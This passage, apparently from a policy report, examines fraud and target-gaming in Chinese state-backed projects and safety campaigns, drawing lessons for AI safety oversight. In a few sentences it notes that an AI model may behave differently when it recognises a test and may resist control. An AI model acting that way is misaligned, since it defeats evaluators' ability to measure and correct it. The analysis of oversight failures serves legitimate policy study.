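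The evidence also comes largely from other fields. The recent scandals were in biomedicine, where Chen says papers follow a fixed format and an author can produce a new one by changing the target gene or protein. Chen also warns that other fields may have avoided such scandals only because they have no one like Geng. IEEE's and ACM's figures are closer to AI, since both publish the proceedings of many computing conferences, but the figures don't cover the leading machine-learning conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICLR. IEEE also gave little or no explanation for most of its retractions, so readers can't tell how many involved fabricated results.

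Genuine papers, like the crystallographer's 279, are a bigger worry than fake ones. An AI researcher who needs publications could run the same safety test on one model after another, or describe work on content filtering as *anquan*, without faking anything. Each paper would add to the count, but none might help anyone keep control of an advanced model. Comparing countries by paper counts is also a problem because American AI companies publish much of their safety research on their own websites, which journal indexes don't cover.

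AI papers are easier to check than cancer papers when researchers release their code and test an open-weight model, because a reader can then rerun the experiment without a laboratory. The number of Chinese safety results that outsiders have reproduced, or that developers have used in their own models, would be much harder to inflate than the number of papers. People presumably count papers because that number is larger and easier to compile.

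## Fraud and waste in state-backed technology projects

Chinese state money has paid for a computer chip that was really American, unfinished electric buses, and half-empty data centers. Fraud deceives whoever pays, an honest failure is a real attempt that did not work, and overbuilding produces working equipment with too few customers. Better inspection can catch fraud, but it does little about a data center that officials built exactly as their superiors wanted.

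### The Hanxin chip

In the early 2000s the government wanted a Chinese digital signal processor, a chip that handles data in phones and cameras. Officials pressed scientists to produce one fast, according to China Daily's *Chip scandal hurts high-tech push* (2006). Chen Jin, who had a doctorate from Texas and had worked for Motorola, joined Shanghai Jiaotong University in 2000 and unveiled the Hanxin-1 in February 2003.

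*從「漢芯事件」看中國的科學腐敗* (Cong Cao, 2008) reconstructs what Chen did from Chinese press investigations. Chen was trained in testing chips and couldn't design one. In August 2002 his brother in the United States bought ten Motorola chips for him. Migrant workers sanded off the Motorola name, a packaging company printed "Hanxin" in its place, and Chen built a music player to demonstrate the chip. He also obtained false papers certifying that Chinese organizations had designed, manufactured, packaged and tested it.

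A panel of eminent scientists and leaders of the state's 863 high-tech program judged the chip to be of advanced international standard. The 863 program was also funding the chip, so some of the judges had a stake in its success. Cao thinks the panel could easily have exposed Chen by testing the chip against the specifications of existing products. It could also have asked where the chip was made and which products would use it, which would have shown that the company's claimed orders for more than a million chips were fictitious. Chen went on to win more than 40 state projects worth over 100 million yuan.

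People who knew about the fraud reported it to more than 40 central and local bodies, which ignored them. In December 2005 at least one whistleblower wrote to the government again, and in January 2006 the allegations appeared online. The university called them fabricated. The science and education ministries and the Shanghai government then investigated and found that the chips did not work as promised. The Register's *Chinese academic fired for ‘faking’ chip designs* (2006) reported that one chip supposedly had two cores but contained only one. China Daily's *Dean sacked for chip research fraud* (2006) reported the official conclusion that Chen had cheated the appraisal teams and the ministries funding him.

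Chen lost his job, and the government ordered him to repay the money and barred him from state research. Nobody had prosecuted him by the time Cao wrote. Two months after the verdict, the science ministry promised a watchdog for research funds and third-party evaluation of results (Wu, 2006, *New watchdog to fight academic fraud*). The ministry also opened a misconduct office in January 2007. These reforms evidently left gaps, since it took a blogger to expose prominent biomedical scholars in 2026.

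### Electric buses that existed on paper

The government wanted cleaner vehicles and an industry to make them, so it paid manufacturers a subsidy for each vehicle sold. *Five NEV swindlers exposed, punished* (Li, 2016) reports that in 2015 five manufacturers collected 1.01 billion yuan by claiming sales of 3,547 vehicles that they hadn't finished or hadn't sold. That is about 285,000 yuan per vehicle. One of the five, Gemsea, faked documents to get 261.6 million yuan, according to IndustryWeek's *Phantom Sales, Faked Papers Found in China Auto Subsidy Probe*.

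Here the government found the fraud by inspecting the industry. In January 2016 the finance ministry and three others began an investigation that covered about 90 manufacturers and 401,000 vehicles. They later penalized seven more companies. For example, according to the state broadcaster CGTN, Chongqing Hengtong had sold 1,176 hybrid buses whose batteries had less capacity than declared. The buses existed, so an inspector who only counted vehicles would have missed the problem.

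Reports of the fraud give very different sums, partly because they count different things:

| Sum in yuan | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 489.4 million | False claims by the five manufacturers, in an early report | Caixin Global's *Electric-Vehicle Makers Face Sanctions For False Claims* (2016) |
| 1.01 billion | Subsidies the five obtained illegally in 2015 | Finance ministry |
| 2.3 billion | Recovered subsidies plus penalties, by March 2017 | Finance minister, in SHINE's *Green energy car firms punished for fraud* |
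| 10 billion | Estimated fraud in the whole program | Caixin Global's *Beijing Recovers 2.3 Billion Yuan Amid Crackdown on Green-Car Subsidy Fraud* (2017) |

Gemsea lost its production license, and all five had to repay the money and pay fines. The government also made cheating less profitable by lowering and capping the subsidies and setting stricter standards for eligible vehicles. Local governments, which had been adding their own payments, could now add no more than half the central subsidy. In the multitask model's terms, the ministries both weakened the reward and improved the measurement.

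The program also helped build a leading industry. Between 2016 and 2020 the government spent 32.9 billion yuan subsidizing more than a million vehicles, according to Jiaxing Li's *NEV companies received USD 5 billion in subsidies from the Chinese government*. The largest recipient was BYD, now one of the world's biggest makers of electric cars. Customers probably deserve some of the credit, because they can quickly tell whether a car works.

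### The chip plant in Wuhan

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing was supposed to make some of China's most advanced chips. The government of Wuhan's Dongxihu district founded it in November 2017 with a company registered by a man named Cao Shan, who promised 1.8 billion yuan for a 90 percent stake, according to KrASIA's *Out of bargaining chips*. The founders had no background in semiconductors, and some lacked college degrees, as ChinaTalk's *Billion Dollar Heist* points out.

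City officials wanted a rival to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and Jane Zhang of the South China Morning Post describes them as quick to accept Cao's promises. At first they had mostly a plan to invest 128 billion yuan and make 14- and 7-nanometer chips. They also had an imported lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon. The local government called it the most advanced ever brought into China, but analysts told Caixin Global (2020) that it was one of several in the country capable of making 7-nanometer chips.

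The project stalled in 2020 when a report revealed that 112.3 billion yuan of the planned 128 billion had never arrived. The local government took over the company that November. Its chief executive, Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, had left and called the experience a "nightmare". When Zhang visited in 2021, the site was empty.

The loss in this case was at most about 15.7 billion yuan, the amount the project received, though people often cite a loss of 128 billion yuan (about $20 billion). It is still unclear how much of the money received was public and where it went.

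ChinaTalk calls Hongxin a fraud. It probably was one, given the founders' empty promises. But the evidence comes from journalists' investigations, whereas the government itself concluded that Chen had faked the Hanxin chips. Parts of Hongxin also look like an honest failure, because Chiang was a real expert and a chip plant can run out of money without anyone lying. In October 2020, after several such projects had collapsed, the NDRC, the planning ministry, complained about companies entering the chip industry with no experience, technology or talent. It warned local governments that whoever backed a project would be responsible for it.

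### Gene-edited babies

He Jiankui's experiment was a failure of ethics oversight. In November 2018, journalists revealed that He, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, had edited the genes of human embryos, which had led to the birth of twin girls. Chinese rules already banned gene editing for reproduction. Researchers were also supposed to get approval from an ethics committee, but He forged the approval certificate and used it to recruit eight couples, according to the official investigation reported by MIT Technology Review. He wanted a world first, and the investigators said his motive was "personal fame".

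The state supported He Jiankui's career. He took part in Thousand Talents, a program that pays scientists to return from abroad, and his gene-sequencing company received government money, according to Caixin Global's *Scientist Who Shocked World Supported By China Biotech Push* (2018). The encyclopedia article *He Jiankui* puts Shenzhen's subsidies to the company at 40 million yuan. State television featured the company's sequencing machine in 2017.

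It is less clear whether the state paid for the embryo experiment. Investigators in Guangdong province concluded that He had raised the money himself. He said he had used his savings and start-up funds from his university, which is public, so even his account includes some state money. But Williams reported in *CRISPR Babies Trial May Have Been Government Funded* that documents written before the scandal name the science ministry, a Shenzhen science commission and the university as funders. He could have listed them to impress people, and he had already forged one document.

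Even if the documents are accurate, the funders may not have known what He Jiankui was doing. Mu-ming Poo, a leading Chinese neuroscientist quoted by BioEdge, said he would be "very surprised" if agencies had officially funded the project, but thought He might have diverted other grants because spending rules were flexible. That seems the most likely explanation. There is no good evidence that anyone in government ordered or approved the experiment.

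He Jiankui lost his job in January 2019, and that December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally. Prosecutors had to use that charge because no law made embryo editing a crime. In March 2021 an amendment to the Criminal Law made implanting a gene-edited embryo punishable by up to seven years in prison. The Civil Code, in force since January 2021, also requires medical research on genes and embryos to respect ethics and public health.

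One later reform also covers AI. Since December 2023, national rules have required outside experts to conduct a second review of certain kinds of risky research. The short list includes human embryo editing, highly autonomous decision systems used where safety is at stake, and algorithms that can sway public opinion. Outside review makes it harder to use a forged certificate, but the process still starts with researchers and their institutions declaring what they are working on, which He Jiankui deliberately avoided doing.

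### Underused data centers

Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) reports that in June 2026 China had more than 500 AI computing centers in operation and nearly 400 more planned or under construction, and that the operating centers used only about 30 percent of their capacity on average. According to a state research academy, the centers could have supplied about 3.8 billion hours of chip time in 2025, and customers used 1.4 billion, or 37 percent.

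Huxiu's commentator blames the way officials turned a national goal into a local one. Beijing wanted computing power that foreign sanctions couldn't cut off. Local officials needed something to show their superiors, and they could point to a computing center's price, number of racks and opening ceremony. Their evaluations therefore depend on what gets built, while companies care whether the chips are reliable and cheap to run. This difference can leave computing centers empty even when nobody has deceived anyone.

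Rivalry between localities made the problem worse. A national program called Eastern Data, Western Computing encouraged data centers in western provinces, where power is cheap. According to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, local governments competed by offering subsidies, tax breaks and cheap rent. Shaanxi built 22 large centers although the program hadn't chosen it as a hub. Some western centers had 20 to 30 percent utilization, against a national goal of more than 60 percent. Chen's *Backlash vs boom* (2026) reports that by July 2026 towns and counties had joined the competition and were beating some major cities to new investments.

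The figures need care, however. The widely repeated claim that 80 percent of Chinese data centers are idle mixes AI centers with ordinary ones that host websites and company records. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), another commentary, also lists five different things that people in the industry call utilization:

| Measure | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Racks filled | Whether the cabinets contain equipment |
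| Equipment switched on | Whether the installed machines keep running |
| Chip load | How hard the chips work while running |
| Effective training | How much work is left after delays, crashes and backups |
| Commercial use | Whether the computing turns into real business |

At one western center, equipment filled less than half the racks, and the installed servers were less than 30 percent used, so less than 15 percent of the planned capacity was in use. A local official could still honestly report a figure close to 50 percent by counting only the filled racks.

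Computing power is also in short supply. Alibaba's chief executive told investors that almost none of the company's chips were idle. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 data centers and finds overbuilding and high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi sell their data to investors, but executives at a November 2026 conference gave a similar account, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). The places with cheap power lack customers, who are in places short of power.

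Some of the mismatch has little to do with officials' careers. American export controls keep the best chips out of China, and developers find Chinese ones harder to program. Many centers date from 2023 and 2024, when planners expected companies to train their own large models, but most companies wanted to run or adapt existing ones. Private investors could easily have made the same mistake. Some of the idle centers may find customers later, as Sixth Tone argues, so it's too early to count all of them as waste.

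Beijing has tried to slow data center construction. Xi Jinping has publicly asked whether every province needs to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The government now wants data centers to reach at least 60 percent utilization, and it wants no new large ones in cities where existing centers are below 50 percent. This could help, but the targets are easier to meet if utilization is measured by filled racks rather than working chips. Authorities are also planning a national network to sell the spare capacity, according to Tom's Hardware.

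### Everyone builds robots

Many localities also choose the same industries. Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 119 mention AI in their new five-year plans and 217 mention high-end equipment manufacturing, according to figures cited by Huxiu. A plan can mention an industry without funding it, so these figures are better evidence of similar ambitions than of duplicated projects.

The NDRC is particularly worried about robots. In November 2025 its spokeswoman, Li Chao, said there were more than 150 makers of humanoid robots and warned against a flood of near-identical products. In August 2026 she again told the industry not to rush in blindly, as 第一财经's *国家发改委谈机器人产业* (2026) reported. At the same briefing she said larger robotics companies' revenue had grown 24.5 percent in the first half of the year, to 165.5 billion yuan.

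Some duplication is useful, because 150 companies will try more designs than five would, and the electric-car industry also had many weak firms in its early years. Duplication becomes wasteful when local subsidies keep companies alive after customers have rejected their products. An official can raise the number of robots deployed by buying more of them. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, argues in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that productivity per worker would be a better measure of success than the number deployed.

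### What the cases can show

These cases are good evidence of how checks fail. In each fraud, officials accepted something easy to produce in place of what they wanted. They took a demonstration as proof of a working chip design, and sales documents as proof that buses were on the road. He Jiankui's forged certificate similarly took the place of an ethics review. A direct check was often easy, but the people who could have made one had little reason to. If they had exposed the fraud, the Hanxin panel would have embarrassed its own program, and Wuhan's leaders would have lost their chip plant.

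The Chinese state has a mixed record of uncovering problems in its own projects. Officials ignored warnings about Chen for as long as they could, and journalists exposed He, as the crowding-out account would predict. But the central government uncovered the vehicle fraud by inspecting the whole industry, and a state research academy published the low figures for computing centers. The central government seems better at finding problems when it sends inspectors who don't answer to the people they inspect, and when what they are looking for can be counted.

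These cases provide almost no evidence of how common fraud is, because they include only the frauds that came to light. A country with 100 frauds that exposes 10 percent of them would have ten scandals, and so would a country with 20 frauds that exposes half. Frauds also become famous because they are unusually large or strange, so the famous ones are not typical.

Of these cases, only the vehicle investigation provides the total needed to calculate a fraud rate. The 3,547 phantom vehicles were 0.9 percent of the 401,000 the investigation covered. If the seven manufacturers penalized later were also among the 90 or so investigated, about 13 percent of those investigated were caught. These figures describe one program during a boom with very generous subsidies, and they exclude any cheating the inspectors didn't find.

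The cases also don't show that state funding produces more fraud than private funding. Jan Hendrik Schön fabricated physics results at Bell Labs, an American corporate laboratory. Theranos, a blood-testing company in California, raised more than $700 million from private investors and secretly ran many of its tests on other companies' machines, much as Chen had relied on Motorola's chips. Its board, like the Hanxin panel, had many eminent members who didn't test the product.

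Countries may differ more in how they punish scientific fraud than in the frauds themselves. Cao contrasts Chen with Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean scientist who falsely claimed to have created stem cells from cloned embryos. Hwang's university set up an investigation that reported within eleven days, and prosecutors charged him. But Chinese authorities do sometimes prosecute scientists, as they did with He Jiankui, who went to prison.

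The Hanxin case suggests that a developer's own demonstration is weak evidence that an AI model is safe, even when experts from the agency that funded the work approve it. Checking a model would also be harder than checking the Hanxin chip. The panel could have compared the chip with a Motorola data sheet, but no such reference exists for a model that may behave differently when it detects a test.

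## What happened when safety was made a target

China has graded its officials on workplace deaths, dirty air, polluted rivers and energy use. Some officials falsified the figures or cleaned up only where their superiors were measuring, but much of the harm did decrease. These campaigns are the closest available test of the mandate account, which holds that the system can deliver safety once leaders make it a priority.

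### Ceilings on deaths

In 2004 the central government began giving every province annual "death ceilings" for several kinds of accident, and officials who exceeded them put their promotions at risk. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Fisman and Wang compared each province's reported deaths with its ceiling and found that, in every category, many provinces finished just below the ceiling and few just above it.

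That pattern is suspicious because the number of deaths varies by chance from year to year. A province that improves its mines to meet a limit of 100 deaths will have 98 in some years and 103 in others. If provinces often report 98 and hardly ever 103, somebody is probably adjusting the count. Some of the bunching could be innocent, because an official close to the limit in November could shut the mines until January. The shortage of counts just above the limit therefore suggests manipulation, but it doesn't show how many deaths went unreported.

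Deaths were sometimes easy to hide. Chinese traffic police count only victims who die within seven days of a crash. In 2008 mine owners in Yu County, near Beijing, hid for 85 days an accident that had killed 35 people, and paid journalists to keep quiet.

Fisman told the American Economic Association that anyone who gives safety inspectors incentives should expect them both to improve safety and to manipulate their results. Some provinces extended the pressure to city officials under "no safety, no promotion" rules, a kind of veto target. Reported deaths fell further in those provinces, but officials there also had more reason to hide deaths.

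Other evidence on whether deaths actually fell is mixed. Hu, Baker and Baker (2011) found that police figures for road deaths fell by about a quarter between 2002 and 2007, while death registrations showed no such fall. The decline in coal mining deaths looks more credible. Official deaths fell from 6,027 in 2004 to 1,384 in 2012, although output grew substantially. Thousands of deaths a year would have been hard to hide, and the government closed many of the small mines where miners were most likely to die. The closures make it difficult to say how much the ceilings contributed.

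An earlier paper by Fisman and Wang, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), gives some reason to credit them. Workers at politically connected companies died at two to three times the rate of workers at unconnected ones, but the gap was smaller in provinces that tied local officials' promotions to safety.

False reports can also get the wrong people promoted. In *The Limits of Meritocracy*, Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang (2016) studied mayors who enforced the One Child Policy. Mayors' self-reported results predicted promotion, but a measure they couldn't manipulate did not.

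### Air monitors that report to Beijing

In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing began posting hourly air-pollution readings on Twitter, which were typically higher than the official ones. At the time, city environment bureaus collected their own data and sent it to the central authorities, who did not validate it. A bureau could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number. The government then built an automated network, at an expected cost of more than 2 billion yuan, that sends readings to Beijing and the public in real time.

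Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the switch to automated reporting to detect cheating at 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities. They compared readings just before and after each city automated, focusing on PM10, particles up to 10 micrometers across. The cities kept the same equipment and method for measuring PM10. There was also no reason for the air to get dirtier on the day a city changed its reporting system, so a sudden jump in readings would point to false reports beforehand.

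Reported PM10 rose by 35 micrograms per cubic meter, or 35 percent of the average level after automation. Neither satellite measurements of haze nor readings from American consulates showed a jump. Greenstone and colleagues also used satellite and weather data to estimate pollution before automation, and found that the true average was 29 percent higher than the cities had reported.

Cheating was common but far from universal, with clear underreporting in 33 of the 74 cities that had good enough data to examine separately. *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), the American Economic Association's summary of the published version, describes the manipulation as widespread. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reran the analysis with different weather data and other changes, and the main results held.

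Officials mostly falsified figures for PM10, the pollutant that determined a city's pollution index more than 90 percent of the time. The central government used that index to judge cities. When monitoring became automatic, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 percent, and sulfur dioxide showed no clear change. Poorer and dirtier cities underreported more, but the study found no robust link between underreporting and the share of a city's civil servants convicted of corruption. Pressure to meet the target seems to explain the false figures better than general dishonesty does.

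The false data also harmed the public. Online searches for anti-smog masks roughly tripled after air monitoring was automated, which suggests that many people had not known how much protection they needed. Some of the increase may have come from the publicity around the new monitors.

### Cleaner factories upstream

Automatic monitors help less when they measure only part of the problem. A water station on a river detects pollution from factories upstream but not from those just downstream. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, by He, Wang and Zhang, used this difference to find where officials enforced the rules. The study covered factories near 161 stations between 2000 and 2007. The government had chosen most of the locations for hydrological reasons before the readings affected officials' careers, so factories on either side should otherwise have been similar.

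Polluting factories just upstream released at least 57 percent less organic pollution than those just downstream. They were also at least 24 percent less productive, largely because they had spent money on treatment equipment that cleaned water without increasing output. Factories in non-polluting industries showed no such gap in productivity.

Several details connect the gap to officials' careers:

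- It appeared in 2003, when Beijing began to link water readings to promotion.
- It was large where the city's Party secretary was young enough to hope for promotion, and small where the secretary was close to the age limit of 57.
- It was wider around automatic stations than around manual ones, where officials could more easily alter the readings.

Better automated monitoring led officials to enforce the rules more strictly, but only where the instruments could detect pollution. Upstream factories paid higher pollution fees than downstream ones even though they polluted less.

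The target nevertheless led to real reductions in pollution. National industrial emissions of organic pollution fell by 27.6 percent between 2000 and 2007, which He and colleagues estimate cost more than 800 billion yuan in lost industrial output. Local officials' willingness to give up that much production for an environmental goal counts against a strong version of the crowding-out account. The loss also suggests that growth and safety competed for the same resources, as they do in the multitask model when γ is positive.

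Regulators on the Yangtze concentrated on the same measure of organic pollution. Chen, Kahn and colleagues argue in *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China* that this gave local officials little reason to reduce other, more harmful pollutants. Polluting businesses also moved upstream to places with looser rules, which increased the damage to everyone downstream.

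Companies can game automatic stations too. VoxChina's *Pollution in the Rain* describes factories that release waste during rainfall. It looks for this by matching daily readings from 147 automatic stations with rainfall records from 2014 to 2019.

### The air did get cleaner

Smog reached some of its worst levels in 2013, and public criticism grew. The next year Premier Li Keqiang declared a "war against pollution", according to *China's air quality policies have swiftly reduced pollution, improved life expectancy* (2025), from the University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index (AQLI). Michael Greenstone, one of the economists who exposed the false data, developed the index and so also helped document the improvement.

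According to AQLI's *China Fact Sheet* (2025), fine-particle pollution fell by 40.8 percent between 2014 and 2023. If the improvement lasts, it will add 1.8 years to average life expectancy in China. These figures come from satellite data, which local officials can't alter. Ground monitors also show a large fall. Tsinghua University's *When the New National Standards Meet the 15th Five-Year Plan* reports that average fine-particle levels in Chinese cities fell by more than 60 percent between 2013 and 2025, while the economy more than doubled.

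Air pollution rose by 3 percent in 2023 and was still more than five times the World Health Organization's guideline. The government has since lowered its own annual limit from 35 to 25 micrograms per cubic meter, according to Caixin's *China Tightens Air Quality Standards for First Time in 14 Years* (2026).

Reported PM10 rose in 2012 and 2013 as cities automated their monitoring, although satellite data showed a downward trend in haze. Honest measurement had made the air look worse at first, and a government that punished cities for the rise would have been punishing accurate reporting. Any first honest count of AI incidents could produce the same misleading rise.

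### Energy targets and power cuts

The five-year plan for 2006–2010 set a binding target to cut energy intensity, the energy used per unit of GDP, by 20 percent. Beijing divided the target among the provinces, which passed it on to cities and large companies. Progress was slow at first, and energy intensity rose again in early 2010, partly because stimulus spending after the financial crisis had revived heavy industry.

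With months left, local governments cut the power, which was the quickest method available. Factories closed for days at a time or ran diesel generators, which burned fuel less efficiently than the grid and contributed to a diesel shortage. In Anping County in Hebei province, officials cut electricity to homes, a hospital and traffic lights. The central government criticized such measures and later announced a reduction of 19.1 percent, just short of the goal.

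A few months of blackouts accounted for less than half of that reduction. The government had also closed inefficient plants and made large companies save energy. But a temporary cut before the deadline counted as much as a new furnace that would save energy for decades.

Energy intensity is also a ratio, so officials can improve it without saving any energy. A province that overstates its GDP by 5 percent lowers its reported intensity by 4.8 percent. A safety score that divides incidents by the number of users or tests would have the same weakness.

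### Disease reporting after SARS

A new disease is a closer comparison for AI incidents than pollution is. Pollution is continuous and a machine can measure it, whereas a new disease begins with a few strange cases that somebody has to recognize and report.

Chinese officials concealed the early spread of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, in 2002 and 2003. Afterwards the government built an online system that let hospitals report infectious diseases directly to national health authorities, and it created a category for pneumonia with no known cause. The system seemed to work in 2013, when China told the World Health Organization about a new bird flu, H7N9, less than six weeks after the first known patient fell ill.

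In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan began seeing patients with an unexplained pneumonia. *China Created a Fail-Safe System to Track Contagions. It Failed.* (The New York Times, 2020) reported that hospitals deferred to local health officials, who preferred to keep bad news from Beijing, instead of using the direct reporting system. National officials learned of the outbreak at the end of the month, after internal notices from Wuhan's health commission leaked online. Police reprimanded doctors, including Li Wenliang, who had warned colleagues. The city announced no new cases for much of early January.

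The system delivered reports automatically, but people still had to decide whether to send them. An air monitor sends its reading regardless of what the mayor wants, whereas a Wuhan doctor had to consider the hospital's leaders, who had to consider the city's leaders. An official deciding whether to report an accident faces the same problem, but in Wuhan it was harder because nobody yet knew how serious the outbreak was.

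The delay came in the kind of case the system existed to catch, when preventing another SARS was already a national priority. But doctors faced uncertainty about a new disease in winter, when pneumonia is common. One failure also doesn't show that the system was useless, since an outbreak that doctors report promptly may never become well known.

### Could AI follow climate change?

Kyle Chan, who writes about Chinese industrial policy, thinks Beijing could come to treat AI safety as its own problem, as it did with climate change. In *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026), he writes that China joined the international panel on climate science as a founding member in 1988 but resisted binding commitments for years. Its leaders said rich countries had caused the problem and should act before poorer ones. Some Chinese commentators called climate policy a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold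 back the country's development.

Chan writes that a study by twelve government agencies helped change minds. Published in 2006 after four years of work, it found that climate change already threatened China's own ecosystems and food supply. By 2011 clean technology was a core part of the five-year plan, and talk of a conspiracy had faded, possibly with help from censors. Chan concludes that Chinese policymakers have to see AI safety as a domestic priority instead of a foreign demand, but they needn't believe that superintelligent AI is close.

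Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that in September 2026 China's foreign ministry dismissed American proposals to slow AI development as "fearmongering", and state media called them a "Cold War playbook". Xi Jinping nevertheless said during his visit to Washington that month that AI must stay under human control. Chinese leaders spoke about climate change in much the same way for years, accepting the problem while objecting to foreign solutions.

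China also has people who could promote a domestic assessment of AI risk. The Carnegie Endowment traces the country's AI safety association to years of work by well-connected figures, including former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, computer scientist Andrew Yao, and State Council adviser Xue Lan.

The comparison is weaker on economic incentives. Solar panels, batteries and electric cars reduced China's dependence on imported fuel and became huge export industries. Chan replies that energy security can't explain everything, because China is moving away from coal, which it has in abundance. That is a good point, but burning less coal also clears smog, which gave leaders another domestic reason to do it. AI safety has no comparable export industry, although buyers might pay more for reliable models. Work to prevent loss of control over AI would benefit every country, including those that paid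 nothing for it.

The 2006 study could also cite droughts in China. A study of AI could cite deepfakes and cyberattacks, but its evidence on loss of control would come mostly from laboratory tests and a few incidents. The 2006 study may not have been decisive for climate policy, since leaders who were already changing their minds might have been more willing to publish it.

The biggest difference between climate and AI is timing. About two decades passed between the founding of the climate panel and the change Chan describes, while AI developers measure progress in months. According to Gittings (2025), in *Existential Risk*, Xi promised in September 2025 to cut emissions by 7 to 10 percent by 2035. Even with climate targets, people can still argue about what should count. The London School of Economics notes that China's measure of carbon intensity now includes industrial emissions that do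 not come from energy use.

### Whether AI risk has the right features

Top leaders eventually paid attention to all of these fields, so high-level priority can't explain why some targets worked better than others. How visible the harm was and how independent the measurement was explain more of the difference.

| Field | Who can see the harm | Who measures it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental deaths | Families, co-workers and witnesses | Mostly local officials | Far fewer reported coal deaths; doubtful road figures |
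| Air pollution | Everyone | Central monitors and satellites | Large real improvement |
| River pollution | People nearby, for some pollutants | Stations at fixed points | Real improvement, with stricter rules just upstream |
| Energy use | Hardly anyone | Local statistics with central checks | Target nearly met, partly through power cuts |
| A new disease | A few doctors at first | Hospitals and local health officials | Prompt report in 2013, concealment in 2019 |
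| Loss of control of AI | A few engineers | Mostly developers | No numerical target yet |

Like air pollution, forbidden political content on a chatbot is easier to detect than a new disease, because any user may see it and regulators can type in their own questions. China should therefore be able to enforce content rules fairly well, but doing so would be little evidence that it can prevent loss of control.

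It is also uncertain how highly Chinese leaders prioritize the risk of losing control of AI. The State Council promises monitoring and early warning, but CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, reported in September 2026 that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo writes that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by switching it off, blacking out the internet and rounding up those responsible. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes a more immediate fear that people will use AI to tear society apart. A government confident that it can switch a system off has less reason to fund research on systems that might resist. It would still depend on someone reporting the problem, and Wuhan's officials were slow to report theirs.

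Independent measurement may be easier to improve than political attention. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Tsinghua researcher Dong argues that replicable third-party tests would turn safety spending from a doubtful compliance cost into an investment with demonstrable value. Dong also acknowledges that the benchmarks, tools and rules are far from settled. Letting an outside tester control the questions solves only part of the measurement problem, because an AI model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

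A cap on the number of AI incidents would probably be a mistake while developers decide what to report, because they could meet it by hiding near misses. Protecting people who report problems and automatically sending some system logs to an outside body would address the weakness that Wuhan exposed.

Model filing covers only public services, so a developer may work hard to make the models behind them pass while taking less care with a more powerful model that only its own staff use. Filing would miss problems in that internal model, as a water station misses pollution from a factory just downstream.

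## Who pays for frontier AI and for safety research

Private investors and company profits pay for most of China's frontier AI, while universities and state laboratories do most of the country's published safety research. This is some evidence against a strong version of the crowding-out account, under which state institutions would neglect safety most. However, spending on frontier AI and spending on safety are hard to compare because hardly anyone publishes what they spend on safety, so researchers mostly count papers and staff instead.

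### Five developers and their owners

| Developer | Owners and main backers | Known state investment |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng and his hedge fund, High-Flyer | None at the start; talks in 2026 about a round led by a state-backed fund |
| Alibaba | Shareholders in New York and Hong Kong | 1 percent of a media subsidiary |
| ByteDance, owner of TikTok | Founders, staff and mostly foreign investment firms | 1 percent of its main Beijing subsidiary |
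| Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi models | Founders and private investors; Alibaba held about 36 percent in 2024 | None prominent in its early rounds |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | A Tsinghua University spin-off, listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | About 1.8 billion yuan from investors owned by three cities, in March 2025 |

The biggest sums come from private companies. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. A month earlier the government had set up a national AI investment fund with 60 billion yuan, less than a sixth as much.

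Public money matters more to Zhipu. According to its listing prospectus, the company spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research in 2024, so the 1.8 billion from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu would have paid for about ten months of that. City investors usually want a company to open a local office and bring business, which suits officials whose superiors grade them on growth.

The amount of money the state invests is a poor measure of its control, though. For very little money, a state-linked fund got 1 percent of the ByteDance subsidiary and one of its three board seats. The seat probably gives officials more say over news and video than over how engineers train a model. Companies can also influence state institutions. Hannas and colleagues describe a national engineering laboratory for deep learning, led by Baidu, which announced in 2017 that it would build a research platform for general AI.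 Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* sensibly describes Chinese companies in general as constrained and prodded by the party-state but not fully controlled by Beijing's bureaucrats.

Chinese AI companies also earn money from public contracts. Alibaba sells cloud services to public bodies, and Zhipu has government customers. Many local governments installed DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025, but anyone can download R1 for free, so some of them may have paid DeepSeek nothing.

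Cities subsidize computing power too. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in computing vouchers for companies. That would be a small sum for Alibaba but could matter a good deal to a start-up. It is hard to tell how much of this support reaches the five developers, and companies can't use vouchers to buy chips that American export controls keep out of the country. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, found that laboratories had learned to manage the chip shortage, partly by having engineers adapt models to Chinese chips.

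Several people told Asia Society that the American restrictions can also undermine safety. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible because a developer short of chips and engineers gives up more capability for every safety test it runs.

### Limits on what staff can say

Employees of private companies still face political constraints. In March 2025, news outlets reported that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel and taken their passports. In September 2026, Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level chip software at DeepSeek, published a blog post about how people might live alongside superhuman AI. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a passage in which Liu suggests that society may move toward communism, starts to describe it, and then stops because he is worried about the censors.

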